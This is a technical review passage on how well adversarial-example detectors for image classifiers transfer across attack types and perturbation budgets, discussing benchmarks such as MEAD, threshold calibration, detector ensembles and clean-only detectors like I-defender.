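These cross-attack results all date from 2017 to 2023, so they don't establish how accurate 2026 detectors are on unseen attacks. The 2026 results for GraphRectify don't establish this either, because the attacks also targeted the detector, and the drop in accuracy from transferring to any one attack can't be determined from an average over four.

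## What happens when the size of the perturbation changes

Metzen and colleagues kept the attack method fixed, using FGSM or BIM, and varied the maximum perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on smaller ones. The results were similar on ten ImageNet classes, with L-infinity limits of 2, 4 and 6 and L2 limits of 400, 800 and 1,200 on the 0 to 255 scale.

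The exception was the L2 version of BIM on ImageNet. When tested at ε = 400, the detector trained at that budget did no better than chance, while the one trained at ε = 1,200 scored 78%, a transfer gap of −0.28. A detector trained at the smallest budget should transfer best, but that budget can also be the hardest to learn from.

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) found a much sharper drop with a detector that takes the image itself as input instead of the activations. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and FGSM examples with ε = 0.03, then tested it on FGSM examples at several values of ε. It flagged every example at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, and 99.97% at 0.03, but only 0.3% at 0.01. Its false positive rate was 0.04%. They got similar results on MNIST and SVHN, and never saw a detection rate between these extremes.

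This detector can't simply have learned that FGSM moves each pixel by exactly 0.03, because it would then have missed the larger steps as well as the smaller ones. It behaved more as if it were flagging any perturbation above a certain size. Gong and colleagues suggest that examples made with a small ε effectively include those made with a larger one. That would explain why transfer works in only one direction, but their table covers only one training value of ε.

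### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose a detector gives each input a single score. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adversarial scores have the same spread but mean s, where s grows with the size of the perturbation. Training places the threshold at s/2, halfway between the two means, which gives the highest accuracy on a set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs.

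| Trained at | Tested at | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | s = 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| s = 4 | s = 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 0.760 |
| s = 1 | s = 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.760 |
| s = 1 | s = 4 | 0.5 | 100.0% | 30.9% | 84.6% | 0.998 |

The detector trained on large perturbations falls to 57% accuracy on small ones, while the detector trained on small perturbations reaches 85% on large ones. Most of this difference arises because small perturbations are harder to detect with any threshold. Using the wrong threshold lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, 12 percentage points on small perturbations (s = 1) and 13 on large ones (s = 4).

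The detector trained at s = 4 misses most small attacks, while the one trained at s = 1 catches nearly all attacks but flags 31% of clean inputs. If one input in a thousand were an attack at s = 4, only about 0.3% of the second detector's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore have high balanced accuracy on attacks of a new size and still be useless in practice.

At s = 1, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.76, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. It doesn't measure whether a threshold still fits. Suppose s is 16.5 at one budget and 5.5 at a third of that budget. A threshold of 8.25, halfway for the larger budget, would miss 99.7% of the smaller attacks, even though the AUROC for them would be above 0.999. The detector of Gong and colleagues also missed 99.7% of attacks at a third of its training budget, so its scores may still have separated those attacks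 from clean images, but the reported accuracy figures aren't enough to tell.

In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), Sterneck, Moitra and Panda trained a detector on FGSM with ε = 3 and tested it on a much weaker PGD attack. Its AUROC was 0.999, but its accuracy was only 50.4%, because it gave nearly every input a score below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would have raised the accuracy above 99%, since about 99% of clean inputs scored below that value and over 99% of the missed adversarial inputs scored above it.

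A designer could have found that threshold without any weak PGD examples by choosing the value that 1% of clean inputs exceed. In the simple model, a threshold set at an FPR of 5% is 1.64 whatever the training budget, so the size of the training attacks no longer affects the result. The detector then catches 99% of attacks at s = 4 but still catches only 26% at s = 1.

### When the ranking fails too

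The detector of Sterneck and colleagues is a network with two fully connected layers, attached to one layer of the classifier. To choose the layer, they compute its adversarial noise sensitivity, which measures how far its activations move when an attacked image replaces the clean one:

ANS = √((a_adv − a)²)

Here a and a_adv are the layer's activations for the clean and the attacked image. On VGG19, a detector placed after layer 7, where sensitivity is high, transferred better between attack strengths than one placed after layer 15, where sensitivity is low.

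Detectors were trained on five versions of PGD, and each detector was tested on all five. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for the weakest version (7 steps, ε = 0.125) and the strongest (200 steps, ε = 8).

| Trained on | VGG19, weakest | VGG19, strongest | ResNet18, weakest | ResNet18, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, ε = 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 steps, ε = 0.125 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
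| 100 steps, ε = 0.125 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 steps, ε = 8 | 0.743 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 200 steps, ε = 8 | 0.618 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Every detector was perfect on the strongest attack, but only those trained on weak attacks worked on the weakest. Sterneck and colleagues call this one-way transferability and explain that the strength of the training attack sets a threshold, which weaker attacks fall below. This explanation fits the case where accuracy was 50.4% and the AUROC was 0.999. It doesn't explain an AUROC of 0.500, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The detectors trained at ε = 8 must have learned scores that don't rank weak attacks above clean images. A detector that gives all of them the same score, for example, would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Such a detector needs retraining, because resetting its threshold won't help.

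The table does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the number of steps and the step size also change. The first three rows share a budget of 0.125, yet VGG19's AUROC falls from 1.000 to 0.901 on the weakest attack. That attack takes 7 steps of 0.007, so it can move a pixel at most 0.049 from its starting value and may use much less of its budget than the longer attacks.

The strong attacks are also far outside the usual range. The weakest version cut ResNet18's accuracy to 0.21%. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, that version would have changed them by only an eighth of a grey level, which could hardly do so much damage, so the values must span a small range such as 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8 lets the attacker replace the whole image. The perfect scores in those columns are therefore little evidence of how well detection transfers to attacks that a person would overlook.

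Larger perturbations are not always easier to detect. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 detector trained on the weakest attack had an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every strength tested. When the adversarial examples came from a different network, its AUROC was 0.364 at the weakest setting and 0 at both settings with ε = 8. It also flagged nearly all the clean images in that test, so the size of the perturbation was probably not the only cause of the low AUROC.

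### AutoAttack at smaller budgets

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the classifier mislabel. Researchers often use it at ε = 8/255 to rank classifiers by how well they resist attack. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that perturbations this large are unrealistic, because even a simple detector catches almost all such attacks.

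One detector applies a Fourier transform, which describes a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, to the classifier's feature maps. A supervised model, either logistic regression or a random forest, then uses the strengths of the waves to separate clean from adversarial inputs. Another version transforms the input image instead.

Lorenz's *Analysis of Adversarial Examples* reports results at five perturbation budgets for a Wide ResNet, a version of ResNet with more feature maps per layer. The table covers the feature-map detector with logistic regression, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. "Undetected" is the share of all images for which the attack fooled the classifier and the detector missed it.

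| Budget | CIFAR-10, attack succeeds | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, undetected | ImageNet, attack succeeds | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.999 | 2.0% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.975 | 7.3% | 100% | 0.998 | 1.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 0.920 | 13.2% | 100% | 0.997 | 2.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 0.757 | 17.1% | 99.95% | 0.957 | 12.7% |
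| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 0.596 | 9.4% | 98.4% | 0.773 | 36.4% |

Lorenz repeated the experiment at each budget, so these drops reflect the difficulty of detecting small perturbations rather than a failure to transfer. LID with logistic regression also got worse at small budgets when Lorenz tested it on one of AutoAttack's components.

An attacker who wants to fool the classifier and avoid detection has to balance the two goals. On CIFAR-10 the best of these budgets is 1/255, because smaller changes rarely fool the classifier. On ImageNet the smallest budget, half a grey level, is best because it still fools the classifier on 98.4% of images. But a change that small may disappear when the attacker saves the image in an 8-bit format, so 1/255 is closer to a practical minimum.

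Lorenz also tested transfer between perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 1/255 on seven data sets. On six of them, the feature-map detector's AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.27 higher when it was fitted at 1/255 and tested at 8/255 than in the other direction. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, the scores were 0.998 and 0.881 respectively. A detector fitted and tested at 1/255 scored 0.957, so fitting at the larger perturbation size lowered the AUROC by about 0.08. This drop reflects worse ranking of the examples, so a new threshold would not recover it.

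CIFAR-10 was the exception. The detector trained on small perturbations scored 0.972 on large ones, and the detector trained on large perturbations scored 0.983 on small ones. The second score is far above the 0.757 of the detector trained at 1/255 itself. That detector may have trained badly, as happened to Metzen and colleagues at ε = 400, or the two experiments may have differed in more than perturbation size.

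A poor threshold can also hurt transfer to larger budgets. On 32×32 ImageNet images, the version that uses the image had an AUROC of 0.915 when fitted at a budget of 1/255 and tested at 8/255, but at its threshold it missed 98% of the attacks.

Some recent work still relies on a single training budget. In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detectors on PGD with ε = 8/255 and chose the best version of each using the same attack and budget. Their average AUROC of 0.877 therefore doesn't measure how well a detector chosen this way would detect PGD at 2/255.

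### Attacks without a budget

CW has no ε to vary, but other settings affect the size of its changes. The confidence setting, κ, is the closest substitute. It sets how far the attack can lower f, the part of its objective that measures whether the classifier is fooled:

f = max(Z_true − max Z_other, −κ)

where Z_true is the logit of the true class and max Z_other is the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, the attack gains nothing more from f once another class draws level. With κ = 10, it keeps pushing until that class leads by 10. How much larger the change becomes depends on the image and the network, so a test that varies κ needs to report the resulting distances too.

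Fixing the constant c in the same objective at a high value, instead of searching for the smallest one that works, gives more weight to fooling the classifier and less to keeping the change small. DeepFool has no comparable search, but Metzen and colleagues capped the size of its changes on ImageNet after finding that it sometimes produced visible distortions.

Attacks with the same cap on perturbation size (ε) can make changes of different sizes. In AutoAttack, FAB is designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while APGD is designed to raise the loss as much as possible within the cap. With ε = 8/255 for both attacks on CIFAR-10, Lorenz's feature-map detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on APGD and 0.811 on FAB. On ImageNet, the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.496. An equal cap therefore does not ensure similar detection, though the attacks' different methods may also contribute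 to the gap.

If an attack changes every pixel value by ε, its L∞ distance is ε at any image size, but its L2 distance is ε√n, where n is the number of values. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so the L2 distance is four times as large at the same ε. This may be one reason why AutoAttack became easier to detect as images grew. On ImageNet pictures, the version of Lorenz's detector that uses the image and a random forest had an AUROC against AutoAttack of 0.85 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.93 at 128 by 128. Its AUROC against DeepFool, which stops soon after the label changes, stayed at 0.50.

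Katzir and Elovici found a near-zero correlation between score and perturbation size, but this does not show how their detector would respond to a change in κ.

### Larger budgets and detector-aware attackers

An attacker who knows about the detector can use a larger perturbation budget to hide from it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (*A Few Large Shifts*, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a version of PGD designed to fool both the classifier and the detector without letting one goal undo the other. They set each detector's false positive rate to 5% and measured the share of images on which the attack failed because the classifier was still right or the detector flagged the image.

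| Detector | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' detector, fitted only on clean images | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| BEYOND, which uses a second pretrained network | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| DLA, the dense-layer alarm model | 62.6% | 0.0% |

All three detectors did worse at the larger budget, and BEYOND fell from first place to second. Some of the drop may come from the classifier, since an attack with a small budget can fail to change its label. But at 8/255 the attack always succeeded against DLA, even though Lorenz's detector caught nearly all AutoAttack examples of that size when the attack ignored the detector. Larger perturbations are easier to detect when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but they give an attacker who does know more room to evade it.

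## Testing and training with several attacks at once

Cross-attack tests usually evaluate a detector on one attack at a time, but an attacker can alter the same image in many ways and needs only one version to fool the classifier and escape the detector. Granese and colleagues built the MEAD benchmark around this problem in 2022. It applies several attacks to each test image and counts the detector as successful on that image only if it flags every version that fools the classifier.

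Suppose three attacks each fool the classifier on all 100 test images, and a detector catches 90% of the examples from each attack. The joint rate is the share of images for which the detector catches all three versions. It is 90% if the misses all fall on the same ten images and 70% if they fall on 30 different images. If the misses are independent, it is 0.9³, or 72.9%. With 13 attacks, the most that MEAD combines, independent misses would cut the joint rate to about 25%.

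The false positive rate stays the same, because each clean image still counts once. The joint rate is appropriate when an attacker can submit every version of an image, but it understates the detector's performance when the attacker gets a single try and can't tell which version will escape detection.

### Attacks and results in MEAD

MEAD runs FGSM, BIM and PGD with four objectives. Two are the usual cross-entropy loss and Gini impurity, which measures uncertainty. The other two, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Fisher-Rao distance, measure how far the classifier's output probabilities move. Attacks with the same norm and budget form a group, and the detector has to catch every attack in the group. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.125, for example, the group contains the 12 combinations of method and objective, plus Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those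 that help. Some attacks, such as DeepFool, form a group of one.

Granese and colleagues trained each supervised detector only on L-infinity PGD with ε = 0.03125 (about 8/255) and tested it on every group. They also tested two clean-only detectors. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it, and MagNet checks how well an autoencoder rebuilds the image. The table gives the average joint AUROC and, for CIFAR-10, the FPR at a joint TPR of 95%.

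| Detector | Main input | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | Hidden activations | 0.515 | 0.530 | 95.2% |
| LID | Hidden activations | 0.854 | 0.640 | 81.8% |
| Natural scene statistics | Pixels | 0.907 | 0.718 | 66.1% |
| Feature squeezing | Classifier outputs | 0.728 | 0.664 | 73.6% |
| MagNet | Rebuilt image | 0.934 | 0.646 | 69.7% |

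None of these detectors would be usable on CIFAR-10, and the two that use hidden activations did worst. The supervised detectors did about as well overall as those trained only on clean inputs, so training on one version of PGD gave little protection against the other attacks.

The ranking of detectors on CIFAR-10 depends on how the attack groups are weighted. The published averages give equal weight to the L1 attacks, the L2 attacks, the L-infinity attacks and a single attack that rotates and shifts the image. Without that last attack, feature squeezing comes first with an average of 0.676, while natural scene statistics falls to 0.663 and LID to 0.560.

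### What lowers a joint score

A low joint score can mean that a detector does poorly on each attack or that it misses different images under different attacks. The L1 groups help separate these causes because they contain only PGD, run once with each objective. On CIFAR-10, natural scene statistics averaged between 0.671 and 0.678 on the separate L1 attacks and 0.629 on all four together, so most of its weakness already appeared on single attacks. Kernel density with uncertainty averaged about 0.70 to 0.74 on the separate attacks but 0.509 on all four together.

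A single attack can also sharply lower a detector's joint score on a group of attacks, so a test that omits that attack can miss the failure. Natural scene statistics had a joint AUROC of 0.960 at an L-infinity budget of 0.0625 and 0.973 at 0.25, but only 0.094 at 0.125, where the group also includes Square Attack.

The hardest objective varied by detector. On the L1 attacks, LID averaged 0.889 against Gini impurity and about 0.69 against each of the other three objectives. Feature squeezing averaged only 0.735 against Gini impurity but about 0.93 against the others, so a designer who tested only with the usual cross-entropy loss would have overrated it.

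A detector's joint score can be higher than its score on one of the attacks in the group. For L2 PGD with ε = 2, kernel density with uncertainty scored 0.771 against Gini impurity alone and 0.813 against all four objectives together. The joint test requires the detector to catch more versions of each image, but the two tests cover different images because MEAD discards versions that fail to fool the classifier. At this budget, the attack succeeded on 94% of images with cross-entropy but on only 70% with Gini impurity.

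Suppose there are 100 images, the Gini attack fools the classifier on 70 of them, and the cross-entropy attack fools it on those 70 and 24 others. A detector that catches every cross-entropy example and 42 of the 70 Gini examples has a TPR of 60% on the Gini attack. In the joint test, the detector succeeds on the same 42 images and on the 24 with no successful Gini version, for a total of 66 out of 94, or 70%.

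### Training on a random mixture of attacks

If one training attack is too narrow, a designer can train the detector on many. In a small two-dimensional test by Granese and colleagues, a detector trained on two attack objectives did worse on each than a detector trained only on that objective, but better than one trained only on the other.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, used a much wider mixture of attacks. In each round, their procedure randomly picks a clean image, an attack method, a norm, the attack's settings and a wrong class. It then runs the attack and keeps the resulting image if the classifier assigns it to the chosen wrong class.

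Their detector uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each unit in the last hidden layer raised or lowered the score of each class. If a class score is a weighted sum of activations, a unit's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation on reference inputs. For example, a unit with a weight of 2, an activation of 1.5 and an average of 0.5 has a SHAP value of 2. A 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 has 64 of these units and ten classes, which gives 640 values, and a small network uses them to classify the input as clean or adversarial. The SHAP values are computed from the 64 activations alone, so they add no information about the input beyond what the activations contain, though they may make that information easier to learn from.

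Fidel and colleagues tested unseen attacks by leaving out one pair of algorithm and norm at a time and training on all the others. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.965 for unseen pairs and 0.966 for seen ones. On MNIST, it was 0.973 for unseen pairs and 0.967 for seen ones. These are among the smallest losses from a change of attack in any of these tests, but the training set could still include attacks similar to the omitted one, such as L-infinity PGD when L2 PGD was left out. Fidel and colleagues also didn't compare training on the mixture with training on a single attack, so the mixture's benefit is unknown.

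A detector can appear to transfer widely when the test attacks are mostly variants of one method. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on one of eight attacks and tested on the others, but seven of the eight are FGSM or close relatives. After training on FGSM, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, an attack designed to hide people's identities from face recognition, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for clean and adversarial inputs) was only 84.4%. Training instead on TIFGSM, an FGSM variant, raised this to 98.1%.

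Leaving out a whole family of attacks is a stricter test. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which represents each run of a network as a graph, trains a detector on attacks that use the classifier's weights and tests it on attacks that use only its outputs, then does the reverse. It treats training on a mixture that contains every test attack as a separate question, because this setup can't measure performance on unseen attacks.

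### Pairing DeepFool with PGD

A smaller mixture might be enough if its attacks have different weaknesses. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests combining detectors trained on DeepFool and PGD. Each detector converts feature maps from five depths of a classifier into five vectors of the same length. It treats these vectors like the words of a sentence and passes them to a small text-classification network. The network's filters cover one to four neighbouring vectors at a time, so they can pick up changes from layer to layer.

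On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, training on DeepFool alone gave an average AUROC above 0.98. Detection was harder on CIFAR-100. The table gives the CIFAR-100 AUROC with a 34-layer ResNet, with L-infinity budgets in brackets.

| Trained on | DeepFool | EAD | CW | PGD (0.02) | AutoAttack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.945 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.348 |
| EAD | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.942 | 0.480 |
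| PGD (8/255) | 0.717 | 0.638 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| PGD (0.02) | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The detector trained on DeepFool gave most AutoAttack examples lower suspicion scores than clean images. The detector trained on PGD at 8/255 separated AutoAttack examples from clean images almost perfectly but did poorly on DeepFool and EAD. For every attack in the study, at least one of the two detectors had an AUROC of 0.917 or more. When the classifier was Inception-V3 instead, that minimum fell to 0.862.

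A combined detector might not do as well, because an operator doesn't know which of the two to trust on a given input. Flagging every input that either detector flags would also combine the false alarms of both. If each flagged a different 5% of clean images, the pair would flag 10%. Wang and colleagues recommend the combination for data sets with many classes but report no test of it.

The best single attack to train on depends on the classifier as well as the data. Training on PGD with the smaller budget seems like a simpler solution for the ResNet, where the detector scored at least 0.84 on every attack. With Inception-V3, the detector trained this way scored only 0.575 on AutoAttack at 8/255.

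Wang and colleagues also added detector-aware attacks to the training data. On CIFAR-10, they ran PGD, alternating between steps to fool the classifier and steps to fool the detector. At first the detector caught 50.7% of these examples, but after five rounds of training on them it caught 95.7%. It then caught at least 98% of examples from a version of PGD that tried to fool both the classifier and the detector in every step. This is a modest test of transfer, because both attacks used PGD and the same information about the detector.

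### Combining detectors with a minimax rule

A designer can also train separate detectors on different attacks and combine their outputs. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) combines four small networks that use only the classifier's logits, not its hidden layers. Each network was trained on L-infinity PGD examples made with a different MEAD objective, with ε = 0.125 on CIFAR-10. The networks did not see the other attack algorithms, norms or budgets during training.

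For a given input, let qₖ be detector k's estimate of the probability that the input is adversarial. The combined estimate is the q that makes the largest of these differences as small as possible:

D(qₖ, q) = qₖ · ln(qₖ / q) + (1 − qₖ) · ln((1 − qₖ) / (1 − q))

D is the KL divergence between the two estimates, which is zero when they agree. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' estimates, with weights recomputed for each input. If three detectors estimate 0.1 and the fourth estimates 0.9, their plain average is 0.3, but the minimax value is 0.5, where D is the same for 0.1 and 0.9. Only the highest and lowest estimates affect the result, since an estimate between them never has the largest D. A single outlying detector therefore has more influence than it would in a plain average, even when it is wrong.

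The individual detectors performed very poorly on some attacks. The one trained on Gini impurity detected none of the examples from L1 PGD with the Fisher-Rao objective and ε = 40, but the combination had an AUROC of 0.921 on the joint test at that budget. The combination's joint AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attack groups as in MEAD, was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the natural scene statistics detector. Without the group that includes Square Attack, the figures are 0.81 and 0.75. Some of the remaining difference may come from the perturbation budgets used in training, because the natural scene statistics detector was trained at ε = 0.03125. The comparison also doesn't show whether the minimax rule is better than a plain average of the same four detectors.

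The combination was still close to chance on the L2 version of CW, with an AUROC of 0.534. Its AUROC on DeepFool was 0.819, but it flagged 54.8% of clean images when set to catch 95% of adversarial examples.

Adding natural scene statistics as a fifth detector helped on some of the attacks where the original four were weaker. At an L-infinity budget of 0.03125, the joint AUROC rose from 0.823 to 0.899, above the 0.830 that natural scene statistics reached alone. On L2 CW, the joint AUROC rose only to 0.541 because none of the five detectors gave a useful signal for that attack.

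### Image features instead of activations

Poor transfer might be a problem with hidden activations themselves. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that doesn't use the protected classifier and instead computes 51 numbers from the image. Of these, 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, nine describe the strengths of coarse and fine patterns, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a set of normal images. A separate, simple classifier then uses these numbers to label the image as normal or adversarial.

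FeatureLens has been compared with HSGL, a detector that groups inputs by which ReLU units are on or off. The reported results for each detector are averages over four training attacks: FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures.

| Detector | Accuracy, same attack | Accuracy, other attacks | AUROC, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, support vector machine | 98.1% | 96.9% | 0.985 |
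| FeatureLens, small neural network | 99.5% | 94.2% | 0.993 |
| FeatureLens, boosted decision trees | 99.7% | 95.2% | 0.996 |
| HSGL, activation patterns | 98.5% | 84.9% | 0.844 |

HSGL did about as well as FeatureLens on attacks seen in training but much worse on other attacks. The averages for other attacks slightly overstate how well all four detectors did, because they include a mixed test set with some examples of the training attack.

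Among the FeatureLens versions, the support vector machine had the lowest accuracy on attacks used in training and the highest on unseen attacks. The boosted trees ranked examples from unseen attacks better, but their decision threshold suited those attacks less well. When trained on PGD and tested on CW, they had an AUROC of 0.998 but an accuracy of 91.6%, so setting the threshold on clean images could probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

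Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the features of clean and adversarial images are linearly separable, but the proof uses a different boundary for each pair of clean and attacked images. Any two different points can be separated linearly, so the proof doesn't show that one boundary will work for all images, let alone for new attacks.

Other comparisons give mixed support for image features. In MEAD, a detector based on natural scene statistics beat both activation-based detectors but failed badly on Square Attack. In tests by Karkar and colleagues, a detector of the same kind transferred much worse than their activation-based one. FeatureLens's advantage over HSGL therefore doesn't establish that image features are generally better than activations for detecting adversarial examples.

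*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) describes a detector that uses the responses of separate models that handle both images and text. After training on PGD alone, it still separated clean images well from those made with CW, AutoAttack and two other unseen attacks. Each attack was scored separately, so the results don't show how often the detector would catch every attacked version of the same image.

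## Detectors fitted only to clean inputs

A designer who can't know which attack will come next can fit a detector only to clean inputs, so that it flags any activations that depart from normal. The case for expecting this detector to catch future attacks has two premises: a detector that never saw an attack cannot overfit to one, and any attack that fools the classifier must push the activations outside their normal range.

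The argument that clean-only detectors should work on unseen attacks assumes that the detector isn't biased towards any particular attack and that every attack leaves a trace in the activations. An unbiased detector may still miss most attacks if they leave the activations looking normal. A detector whose settings suit PGD may use the wrong layer to detect other attacks, even if they all leave a trace. In the MEAD benchmark, clean-only detectors did no better overall than supervised ones, which is a good reason to check each assumption separately.

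### A model of normal activations for each class

In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (2018), Zheng and Hong chose not to model the activations of adversarial inputs, because those activations depend on the attack used. They also reasoned that when a network mistakes an attacked image for a bird, its hidden activations should still differ from those that real bird images produce.

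Their detector, I-defender, describes the clean activations h of each class c with a Gaussian mixture:

p(h | c) = Σₖ wₖ · N(h; μ_ck, Σ_ck)

Each N is a Gaussian with its own mean μ_ck and covariance Σ_ck, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The Mahalanobis detector uses a single Gaussian per class, so it can treat the empty space between two groups of birds as normal, whereas a mixture can give each group its own Gaussian. I-defender flags an input if its likelihood under the class's mixture falls below that class's threshold, which Zheng and Hong set so that 95% or 99% of the clean training images pass.

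I-defender was compared on CIFAR-10 with two supervised detectors, SafetyNet and the detector network of Metzen and colleagues. Both supervised detectors were trained on the L-infinity version of BIM, at a strength that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 13%. The table gives the scores in percent, with the classifier's accuracy under each attack in brackets.

| Attack | Detector network | SafetyNet | I-defender, 95% threshold |
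|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity BIM (13%), the training attack | 98.2 | 92.5 | 81.3 |
| L2 BIM (11%) | 98.7 | 93.9 | 79.4 |
| FGSM (28%) | 69.0 | 74.5 | 87.5 |
| DeepFool (25%) | 49.3 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Weaker L-infinity BIM (30%) | 49.3 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Weaker FGSM (46%) | 49.3 | 60.9 | 85.0 |

Zheng and Hong call these scores AUCs, but I-defender's scores change with its threshold, so they are more likely balanced accuracies. On the five attacks that the supervised detectors had not seen, I-defender averaged 83.7, SafetyNet 78.5 and the detector network 63.1. I-defender's scores always stayed above chance but well below the detector network's best. If they are balanced accuracies, I-defender caught between 62% and 80% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

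The comparison is slightly inexact because Zheng and Hong copied the supervised detectors' scores from the SafetyNet paper, which used a different ResNet. They adjusted their own attacks until their classifier's accuracy matched the accuracy reported in that paper.

I-defender's developers also tested it against an attacker who knows the method and optimizes for activations that look normal for a wrong class. With an L-infinity budget of 0.013 (about 3/255), this attack cut I-defender's score on the attacked network to about 59%, not far above chance. On the same images, a separately trained network with its own I-defender scored about 83%, which the developers see as encouraging for defenders who keep their weights secret. But the result on the first network undermines the premise that a successful attack must push activations outside the normal range, because many attacks evidently succeeded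 without doing so.

### Adversarial examples that look more normal than the original

Even Carlini-Wagner (CW) examples made without a detector in mind can score in the normal range for clean inputs. Kernel density detection failed on CIFAR-10 for this reason. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, 80% of these examples had a higher density than the original images. For example, a cat image altered to be classified as a dog was usually more typical of dogs than the original was of cats.

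This limits how many attacks any density threshold can catch. If an attack raises an image's density and the detector still flags the result, it would also have flagged the original, whose density was lower. The true positive rate therefore can't exceed 20%, the share of examples whose density fell, plus the false positive rate on the originals. If the detector flags 5% of clean images, it catches at most 25% of these attacks.

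Feinman and colleagues got the opposite result on the same data set. But the premise covers every successful attack, so one set of exceptions this large is enough to refute it for this score.

On MNIST, where kernel density did work, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack that applied whenever an example's density was below the median for the training images. The resulting examples evaded the detector, but their average L2 distance from the original images rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing the changes. The attack needed only 100 randomly chosen training images to estimate the density, and it worked just as well with images that the defender had not used.

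Adversarial images can also fall outside the normal range for reasons specific to one data set. Carlini and Wagner studied a detector that applies principal component analysis to the pixels. They found that it worked on MNIST because the borders of clean images are almost always black, while typical attacks put faint values there. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

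Kernel density detection uses activations from only one layer. An attacked image that looks like a typical dog in the last hidden layer may still look like a cat in earlier ones. Katzir and Elovici's detector was based on this idea. If a detector checked whether activations were consistent across layers, an attacker would have to find a combination of activations that is normal as a whole. Two recent methods do this check by predicting one layer's activations from another's.

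### Predicting late layers from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, call their method Layer Regression. It takes parts of the activations of three earlier layers and joins them into one vector v. A small network m with two hidden layers then learns, from clean images only, to predict the classifier's final feature vector a, the one just before the class scores. The detector's score is the prediction error:

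error = ‖m(v) − a‖²

An attack should barely change *v* but change *a* considerably, so the prediction will be wrong. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the prediction errors on clean images.

The paper offers a proof that an attack changes the last layer more than the first. The key step, that the perturbation grows as it passes through the network, relies on the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about changes aligned with the weights. That argument describes what attacks usually do, so it doesn't rule out an attack that fools the classifier while keeping the late features close to what the early ones predict.

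The final features are easy to predict from layers close to the output, but the attack has already changed those layers too. It hardly changes the first layer, but predicting the final features from that layer is hard. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four choices of input layers on DeiT, a transformer image classifier, with CIFAR-100. They used the attacks PGD and PIF. PIF is a gradient attack that spreads its changes over patches of the image.

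| Input to the prediction | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Layers 8, 13 and 17 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The same detector, fitted to the same clean images, can be quite good or nearly useless depending on a choice that the clean images didn't determine.

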